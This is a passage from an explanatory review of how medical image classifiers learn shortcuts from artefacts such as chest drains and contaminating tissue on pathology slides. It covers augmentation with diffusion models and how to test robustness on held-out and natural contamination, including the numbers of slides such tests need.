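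In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models? Not So Fast* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila were sceptical of such remedies. Removing ink, hair or a frame that covers the lesion carries the same risk as removing opaque ink from a slide.

### Adding and removing devices with diffusion models

Diffusion models can now edit a radiograph more convincingly than simple pasting can. In principle, they can supply images that hospitals rarely have, such as the same patient with and without a drain.

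In *PRISM*, Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the general image generator Stable Diffusion on CheXpert, a public collection of over 200,000 chest radiographs. They turned the labels into short captions so that a user could request the same chest with or without medical devices such as pacemakers, wires and tubes. They also used the generator to add and remove signs of disease, and then retrained a classifier on both real and generated images.

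Accuracy on real test images rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and from 0.87 to 0.90 for an enlarged heart. But the main results don't separate images with devices from those without. Effusion and devices tend to appear together in CheXpert, and a classifier can gain accuracy on this test by using devices to predict effusion, so the improvement doesn't show that the classifier stopped doing this. It may instead come from the edits to the disease or from having more training images.

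In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) trained three pneumothorax classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of positive images had a drain, where 50% meant no link between drain and diagnosis. They then used a diffusion model to add or remove drains in the test images and measured how much the predictions changed.

| Positive training images with a drain | AUROC on balanced real images | Average change in prediction |
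|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The weaker the link between drains and pneumothorax in the training data, the less drains affected the classifier's output. However, the AUROC was 0.02 lower when the link was removed entirely than when it was weakened. This difference may be chance, but a model can stop using drains without getting better at finding pneumothoraces.

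For the classifier with the strongest link, adding a drain raised the predicted probability by 0.22 on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Perhaps the generator left traces of the drain when removing it, or the classifier also used the wires and other signs of intensive care that remained. If so, a classifier trained on these edited images could learn from the same cues. Weng, Pegios and colleagues suggest using their edits for training but did not test this.

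A generator can also reproduce the link between artefact and disease that it is meant to break. If most drains in its training data accompany a pneumothorax, it may add a little trapped air when it adds a drain, which would make the original label wrong. Weng, Pegios and colleagues reduced this risk by training the network that guides the edits on diseased images only, and by limiting each edit to a small area. *RoentMod* (2025) instead adds the disease to an existing radiograph and aims to keep everything else the same, which could supply pneumothoraces without drains.

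*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) has the most careful design, though it concerns a different clue. It tried to stop a classifier from using the X-ray view, the direction in which the beam passed through the chest. When the training data also included generated images with the opposite view, the classifier relied less on the view and did no worse at its main task. The researchers checked the result with a different generator, since the classifier might have seemed robust only because it had learned patterns specific to the first one.

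A search for 2025 and 2026 work found no study that used a diffusion model to add or remove devices, retrained on the edited images, and reported accuracy on real images without the device. The clear gains on images without the device come from Zhao and colleagues, who used only real images.

### When fixing one clue strengthens another

Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that making a model rely less on one misleading clue can make it rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this result puzzling and says there has been no theory of when it happens. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the same warning and adds that most tests check only whether a model avoids clues researchers already know about.

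Inserting drains can produce this effect on its own. Suppose radiographers write "portable" on every image with a real drain and on 20% of the others, whatever the diagnosis. The word then appears on 84% of positive images and 28% of negative ones, but it doesn't help a model that can detect the drain, because it is on every image with a drain and is equally common in both diagnoses among the rest.

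Now the developer pastes drains into 78% of the drain-free negatives. In a set of 100 positive and 100 negative images, 80 of each then have a drain, so the drain no longer helps the model tell them apart. All 80 positives with a drain also have the word, but only 24 of the negatives with a drain do: the 10 with real drains and 14 of the 70 with pasted ones. Among images with a drain, the word is therefore 3.3 times as common in positives as in negatives, and the model can use it instead of the drain, even if the pasted drains look perfect.

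Balancing real images would avoid the problem in this example, because every real image with a drain also contains the word, whatever the diagnosis. It would not help if the word were independently linked to the disease, for instance because sicker patients more often have bedside X-rays. The developer would then have to balance drains and the word together, and the number of groups doubles with each new yes-or-no clue.

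*MIMM-X* (2025) tries to handle several clues at once. In one experiment, models learned to detect pleural effusion from training data that linked it to the patient's sex, age and a third factor. Ordinary training gave 85.4% accuracy on test data with the same links and 57.4% when the links were reversed. MIMM-X gave 81.7% and 70.2%. On balanced data, accuracy rose only from 71.5% to 72.9%, so the MIMM-X model depended much less on the links but was hardly better at detecting effusion.

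These methods still need someone to list the misleading clues. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) instead generates images that change the classifier's answer and asks a teacher, which can be a person, whether the change was medically relevant. The paper reports that this works without knowing the misleading clue in advance. The teacher must still recognise an irrelevant change, and *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a proof that training data alone cannot always settle which changes are irrelevant, because the same data can support different explanations of which feature will remain reliable elsewhere.

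A developer who augments against one artefact should therefore also test the others. In the drain example, the developer would measure how much predictions change when lettering, wires or pacemakers are added or removed, before and after the new training. If predictions come to depend less on drains but more on lettering, the model may do no better on an untreated patient at another hospital.

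## Testing on contamination the model has never seen

Developers can easily test a model on the same kinds of inserted contamination it was trained on, such as bubbles or bladder tissue. Hospitals need to know whether the model also works on images with natural contamination, including kinds absent from training. Some tests provide much better evidence of this than others.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

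The weakest test uses new examples of an artefact the model was trained on. The developer cuts bubbles out of slides not used in training and pastes them in with the same software. A model that passes has not simply memorised the training bubbles, but it may still rely on the soft edges or slight blur that the software leaves.

A harder test uses the same artefact made by a different method. If the training bubbles were cut out and pasted in, the test bubbles could be drawn, generated, or trapped under a real cover glass by a technician. Passing this test suggests that the model has learned to handle bubbles and not just traces of pasting. The chest radiograph experiment that used a second image generator to check the result was a test of this kind, although it concerned the X-ray view rather than foreign material.

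A developer can also hold out an artefact type, for instance by training without any fibres and then testing on them. If the model passes, that is evidence that it can ignore material it was not trained on. How far that ability extends depends on how much fibres resemble the artefacts in the training set.

Testing at a new hospital changes the stain, scanner, staff and patients at once. If the model passes, the benefit holds despite those changes, but the model may not have been tested on new kinds of contamination, because the new hospital may have the same bubbles and folds as the old one.

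The strongest test uses natural contamination in consecutive cases. The laboratory includes every slide in the order it arrives, so nobody chooses the contaminants and they occur in their usual types, sizes and proportions. If enough slides are contaminated, passing the test is evidence of how often contamination causes errors at that hospital. That rate may differ elsewhere, or after the hospital changes its procedures.

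This order is only approximate. A model could do well at a new hospital and badly on a held-out type of contamination, so a developer needs both tests.

| Test | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New examples, pasted the same way | Parreño Centeno and colleagues (PathQCAug) | Macro Dice 0.059 higher than without augmentation |
| Same artefact, made another way | GrandQC, tested on artefacts a technician created | Good at outlining clean tissue, but mistook a quarter of the foreign-object area for bubbles |
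| Held-out artefact type | Moutselos and Maglogiannis | Leaving a type out made no difference, but the training examples had hardly helped in the first place |
| New hospital or collection | Jurgas and colleagues | AUROC of an artefact detector rose by 0.011, which was not significant |
| New hospital or collection | Zhao and colleagues | Better detection of pneumothorax without a drain |
| Natural contamination in consecutive cases | None of these | |

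Only the first and fifth rows concern models that analyse disease, and one of these, the pneumothorax model, was trained on rebalanced real images instead of images with inserted drains. For disease models trained on inserted material, the table therefore contains only results from the weakest test.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Experiments with ordinary photographs suggest that a type of contamination left out of training can be very difficult for a model. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and neural networks sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. Networks trained on a particular distortion beat people on it by a large margin, but the skill hardly transferred to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns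 random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look quite similar to people.

Training on more kinds of image did not solve the problem. The team trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out one type of noise, then tested them on the missing noise. Their accuracy was 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

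People coped with most of the distortions much better than standard networks did, even though many were new to them, so broad robustness is possible in principle. The experiment is an imperfect match for contamination, because noise alters the whole picture while a bubble or a floater leaves most of it intact. The networks also learned from scratch, and a large modern encoder may transfer better. Still, the result shows that a model can handle eight types of image and fail on a ninth.

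Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, investigated when such training does transfer. They measured how similar the training alterations were to the test corruptions. For an alteration t, they calculated the average change it causes in a network's features,

f(t) = Eₓ[φ(t(x)) − φ(x)],

where φ(x) is the feature vector of image x. The distance between an augmentation method and a type of corruption is then

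d = min₍a∈A₎ ‖f(a) − E_c f(c)‖,

where A is a large random sample of the alterations the method can produce and E_c is the average over examples of the corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration because a network needs only a small fraction of similar training examples to cope with a corruption.

The team trained models on 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and tested them on 15 types of corruption. For 12 of the 15, error tended to rise with the distance between the training alterations and the corruption, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Training on overlaid, shifted copies of an image, for example, helped with motion blur because they look blurred. So a corruption can be absent from training and still resemble the images the model was trained on.

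They then created ten corruptions unlike those in a standard benchmark but about equally hard for a model with ordinary training. The table shows how many percentage points each augmentation method took off the error rate.

| Augmentation | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AutoAugment (a learned set of common alterations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
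| AugMix (several simple alterations mixed together) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (which alters a network's internal representation of the image) | 17.1 | 9.4 |

The narrowest method lost nearly all its benefit, while the broader ones kept more than half. The last row is less exact because the team used a ready-made model with different training settings. These results are the best reason to train on many kinds of foreign material, since a wider range is more likely to include something resembling whatever turns up later.

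A developer could use a pathology encoder's features to calculate the same kind of distance between a held-out artefact and the training artefacts, and report it beside the test result. Success on cotton fibres after training on synthetic threads, for example, would not be very impressive. But the distance is not always reliable. Mintun and colleagues found that every method helped with one of the new corruptions even though it was dissimilar by this measure, and that the distance hardly predicted the error for changes in brightness.

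They also argue that the corruption types should themselves be treated as a tiny data set. Developers who adjust their method until it does well on a held-out type have effectively trained on that type, so they need some types for choosing settings and others for the final test. This is hard with the five or six types in most artefact collections.

### Leaving out one tissue at a time

For foreign tissue, a developer can hold out each tissue in turn. The nine tissues in the Northwestern experiment would be a reasonable start. A prostate model could use eight of them, because the ninth is prostate. The procedure is:

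1. Choose a tissue, such as bladder, and remove all of it from the contaminants used in training.
2. Train the model with the other seven.
3. Add bladder patches to slides from patients who were not in the training set, and compare the diagnoses with and without them.
4. Repeat for every tissue, with several random seeds.
5. Report the worst result beside the average.

The average alone can be misleading. Suppose seven of the tissues each raise the false-positive rate by 1 percentage point and bladder raises it by 9. The average is 2 points, but a laboratory that handles many bladder specimens will often have bladder contamination, which does the most harm.

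The worst result is partly a matter of chance. If all eight tissues were equally harmful and the eight estimates were independent, the highest would still be about 1.4 standard errors above the average. The developer should therefore report the worst result's confidence interval and ideally test that tissue again on new slides.

Two more models are needed for comparison, one trained without foreign tissue and one trained on all eight tissues. With tissue k added to the test slides, let e₀ be the error rate of the model trained without foreign tissue, e₋ₖ that of the model trained on every tissue except k, and e_all that of the model trained on all of them. Then

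Tₖ = (e₀ − e₋ₖ) / (e₀ − e_all)

is the share of the benefit that carries over to a tissue the model has not trained on. In the Northwestern test, 10% bladder tissue gave about 51 false positives among 314 benign cases. If training on all eight tissues reduced that to 22, and training on all but bladder reduced it to 45, the share would be 6/29, or 21%. A similar calculation for the photographs that Geirhos and colleagues used gives about an eighth at most. The measure is meaningless for a tissue that causes few errors to begin with, because the denominator is then close to zero.

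Similar tissues should also be left out together. Colon and small bowel both contain intestinal-type glands, so a model trained on one may ignore the other because they look alike. The same could apply to placenta, umbilical cord and the blood that arrived with a placenta. A stricter version would leave out five groups in turn: bowel, placental material, bladder, fallopian tube and skin.

The developer must choose settings, such as the weight of the attention penalty, without using the left-out tissue. For each of the eight left-out tissues, the developer can compare settings by leaving out each of the remaining seven in turn, which takes 8 × 7 = 56 training runs for every setting and seed. That is feasible because every run can reuse the stored feature vectors. Unlike the Northwestern test, this test needs slides from several patients for each tissue.

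A model could pass this test by using the staining shortcut described earlier and ignoring any patch whose stain differs from the rest of the slide. Inserting benign prostate tissue from another patient would help detect this. Better still, the laboratory could place fragments of other organs beside prostate tissue on the glass and stain them together.

Another limitation is that a pathology foundation model used as the encoder has probably already trained on most of these organs, so the held-out tissue is new only to the attention network and the classifier. The test is still relevant because a hospital would use the system in the same way.

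There is a precedent in pathology for leaving classes out of training. In *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava trained classifiers on eight types of breast lesion or nine types of colorectal tissue, leaving out two or three types at a time, and measured how well different methods detected the missing types. The best combinations of network and detector reached an AUROC of about 0.87 for the breast lesions and 0.93 for the colorectal tissue, but no detector was best throughout. These figures are averages over several splits, so they do not show the worst case. The researchers expected muscle to be much harder to detect than fat, because it looks like the fibrous tissue around a tumour.

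### From simulated changes to natural ones

Success on simulated artefacts may not carry over to natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied the general problem by testing 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise or blur. Others were natural, with unaltered images from a different source or a later collection.

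A model that is more accurate in general usually also does better under changed conditions. To separate robustness from accuracy, the team calculated

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the changed one. β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the changed set that one would expect of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. A positive ρ means that the model is more robust than its general accuracy would predict.

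Robustness to synthetic corruptions was only weakly correlated (r = 0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in much the same way as the original test set. The correlation for resistance to adversarial attacks was −0.05. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural changes, and it did so inconsistently. One of the best models reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, while another model trained on 300 million images showed no benefit.

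This is a strong reason not to substitute an average score on simulated artefacts for a test on natural ones. It is weaker evidence against training on pasted artefacts, because the photographs in ImageNetV2 do not contain the noise and blur that the robust models trained on, whereas a natural bubble has a lot in common with a pasted one. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over to real images when the simulated and real changes look alike, which could explain why other researchers have reached more optimistic conclusions than Taori and colleagues.

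Their separation of robustness from accuracy would also improve contamination tests. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate after the larger drop, so a developer who reports only the drop could make a poor model look good. PathQCAug avoids this problem because the scores before any insertion were nearly the same with and without augmentation.

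### New hospitals and new stains

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied which alterations to training images help a model at a hospital it was not trained on. They distinguish incidental differences between hospitals, which training should randomise, from informative ones, which it should preserve. In CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph-node images, stain colour is incidental. Cancer stage also varies between hospitals, but the tissue features associated with it help a model find tumour.

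Randomly varying the stain colour gave 90.5% accuracy on patches from outside the training hospitals, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method. With CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions, it raised accuracy only from 96.0% to 97.1%. That removed about a quarter of the errors, but the smaller gain suggests that results from older networks can overstate how much augmentation will help a modern one.

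In another experiment, they trained a model to identify animals in photographs from fixed cameras, cutting out the animals and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The F1 score at new cameras was 30.2% without pasting, 34.7% with pasting onto any background, and 36.5% with pasting only onto backgrounds from cameras that had recorded the same species. The restriction helped because habitat is a genuine clue to the animal. The earlier warning about lymph-node models and tissue from other organs is based on the same principle.

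They also prove a result for a simple linear model with unlimited images from each hospital. If D is the number of training hospitals, p the number of features that vary between hospitals, and D is smaller than p, the average excess error at new hospitals without augmentation is at least

E₀(1 − D/p),

where E₀ is the excess error of a model that ignores all p features. With 3 hospitals and 30 such features, this is 90% of E₀, however many images each hospital supplies. Randomising the incidental features helps because the model then has fewer features to learn from the same few hospitals. The theory is not about floaters, but the same reasoning suggests that thousands of patches from one bladder slide are a poor substitute for slides from ten patients.

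More recent work has tested whole-slide models that use pathology foundation encoders. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) examined 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, from slides of colorectal cancer. They digitally changed the staining of slides from 738 patients to match four conditions chosen from a library of real stains and scanners.

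The difference between a model's best and worst AUROC across the staining conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. The model's ordinary AUROC explained only about 5% of the variation in this difference (r = −0.22). This supports the advice to measure robustness separately, even though 300 of the models had the same basic design and came from the same public collection. But the staining changes were simulated, so the experiment can't show whether robustness to them predicts robustness to natural ones.

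The simulated stains in this design match measured ones, and contamination tests could also be based on measurements. A developer could survey real floaters and draw the sizes and tissues from that survey instead of adding an arbitrary 10% dose.

Robustness also depends on the task. Oh and colleagues applied the same types of simulated blur, colour change and artefact to both their datasets. For one network design, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 90.1% on colorectal tissue but from 95.1% to 67.4% on breast lesions. A training method tested on one organ may therefore not work equally well on another.

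### Natural cases

Most published examples of natural contamination misleading a model are incidental findings in papers about something else. Two are the floater that Liu and colleagues found in the CAMELYON slides and the scrap of stomach behind the only false positive in Naito and colleagues' pancreas test. Irmakci and colleagues cite a related case, in which a lymph-node model by Campanella and colleagues mistook a benign papillary inclusion for cancer. An inclusion is a small piece of tissue that grows inside the node, so it belongs to the patient and is not a floater, but it poses the same problem for a model that has rarely or never trained on such tissue.

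Irmakci and colleagues note that pathology textbooks describe stomach tissue as "ever present" in biopsies taken through the stomach wall. The risk in routine use may therefore be higher than Naito and colleagues' single false positive suggests.

These cases show that the errors happen but not how often. The important figure is the proportion of contaminated slides that the model gets wrong, which requires also counting those it gets right. The model's one error among the 34 pancreas slides would be an error rate of 10% on contaminated slides if 10 of them contained stomach, or 100% if only one did.

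Hospitals that already use diagnostic models could collect natural cases during routine work. Paige Prostate, for example, is approved by the US Food and Drug Administration for detecting cancer in prostate needle biopsies. Whenever a pathologist overrules a positive result, they could record whether the cause was bowel tissue, ink, a fold or something else. This would take little extra work, but it would miss cancers that both the model and the pathologist overlooked. The hospital would also have to look for contamination on slides that the model classified correctly, because reviewing only false alarms would make every contaminant seem harmful.

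Irmakci and colleagues report that Wright and colleagues found that including images with artefacts in training made a model more robust to those artefacts, with no loss of performance on clean images. This doesn't establish whether the model also becomes more robust to kinds of artefact that weren't in its training images.

Prostate biopsies that contain bowel would allow a more demanding test. According to Oh and colleagues, Linmans and colleagues used such biopsies to test detectors of unfamiliar tissue, with bowel-free biopsies as the normal cases. Oh and colleagues object that bowel in a prostate biopsy usually does not change the diagnosis, so a good diagnostic model should ignore it, and a detector should raise an alarm only when the model is likely to be wrong. The objection is reasonable, and for the same reason these biopsies are well suited to testing a model trained on foreign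 tissue. A researcher could train one model with no insertions, one with inserted bowel, and one with every other foreign tissue inserted but no bowel, then compare their errors on the natural biopsies. If the last model did nearly as well as the one trained on bowel, that would be direct evidence of protection against natural contamination of an unseen kind, which none of the experiments in the table of five tests provides.

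### How many slides a real test needs

In a test on consecutive cases, most slides have no contamination and reveal nothing about its effects. If 3% of slides are contaminated, a laboratory needs about 100/0.03, or 3,300, to obtain 100 contaminated ones. It needs far more to obtain 100 that carry a high risk of misdiagnosis. With the figures that Irmakci and colleagues use, in which 0.4% of contaminants are high-risk, the number is

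100 / (0.03 × 0.004) ≈ 830,000.

Those figures combine two arms of the 1994 survey, so this is probably too low. The table also gives the numbers from the retrospective arm alone.

| To obtain 100 slides with | Figures from Irmakci and colleagues | Retrospective arm only |
|---|---|---|
| Any contaminant | 3,300 | 3,400 |
| A contaminant that is tumour | 26,000 | 57,000 |
| A contaminant that is high-risk, or causes severe diagnostic difficulty | 830,000 | 3.4 million |

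Someone also has to look for the contaminants, because a laboratory's routine records miss nearly all of them. At a minute per slide, checking 3,300 slides would take about 55 hours, and checking 830,000 would take nearly 14,000 hours. Even a hospital that produces a million slides a year would need ten months to produce 830,000.

A hundred contaminated slides is still a small sample. If the model makes no errors on n slides, the highest error rate p that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

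(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n. With 100 slides, the true error rate could therefore be as high as 3%. A model that gets 1 in 100 contaminated slides wrong would pass without a single error more than a third of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 contaminated slides without an error, or 10,000 consecutive slides.

The result is much less certain for any particular kind of contaminant. If 12.7% of contaminants are tumour, a test with 100 contaminated slides includes only about 13 with foreign tumour. Even if the model gets all 13 right, its error rate for tumour contaminants could be as high as 21%.

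Models also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to contamination. The Northwestern prostate model wrongly found cancer in 20 of 314 benign cases before anyone added foreign tissue, so it would probably make about six false positives on 100 contaminated benign slides even if the contaminant had no effect. When a contaminant lies beside the patient's tissue, a pathologist can outline it and the developer can run the model with and without the outlined patches. The developer can then count the diagnoses that are correct without the contaminant but wrong with it.

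### Enriched collections and their biases

Slides with rare contaminants accumulate so slowly that laboratories need enriched collections, in which contaminated slides are much more common than in ordinary work. To build one, they can search incident reports, ask pathologists to save floaters, pool slides with other hospitals, or contaminate spare slides on purpose. A pooled collection could realistically contain 100 slides with foreign tumour, while a single laboratory might have to examine tens of thousands of consecutive slides to find that many.

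Enrichment changes which contaminants are in the test. A pathologist can only save a floater that they notice, so the collection will have too many large, obvious fragments and too few that blend in with the patient's tissue. It will also lack the kind of contamination that only DNA testing detected in the prostate biopsies mentioned earlier. People mostly file incident reports about contamination that caused trouble, so a collection based on these reports may contain unusually difficult cases and make the model look worse than it is.

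The contaminated slides may also differ from the clean ones in other ways. If the slides with floaters come from several hospitals over ten years and the clean slides from one hospital last month, differences in staining could affect the error rates. A better comparison uses clean slides from the same laboratory, organ and week as the contaminated ones. Testing the model on each contaminated slide with and without its contaminant avoids most of this problem, because each slide serves as its own control.

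The proportions in an enriched collection are artificial, so its overall error rate does not apply to routine work. A laboratory can correct for this if it knows how common each kind of contaminant is. If wₖ is the share of natural contaminants that are of kind k, and eₖ the model's error rate on that kind, the expected error rate on naturally contaminated slides is

e = Σₖ wₖeₖ.

Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of slides with non-tumour contaminants and 25% of slides with foreign tumour. In a collection with equal numbers of each, its error rate is 13.5%. If tumour makes up 13% of natural contaminants, the expected error rate on naturally contaminated slides is 0.87 × 2% + 0.13 × 25%, or about 5%.

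A practical test could therefore combine the two kinds of sample. Carefully checking a few thousand consecutive slides for foreign tissue would show how common each kind of contaminant is, and an enriched collection would provide enough examples to measure the model's error rate on each. The correction still assumes that the collected examples of each kind are typical. It also cannot account for fragments that nobody noticed, so the laboratory should check some of the consecutive slides by DNA testing as well as by eye.
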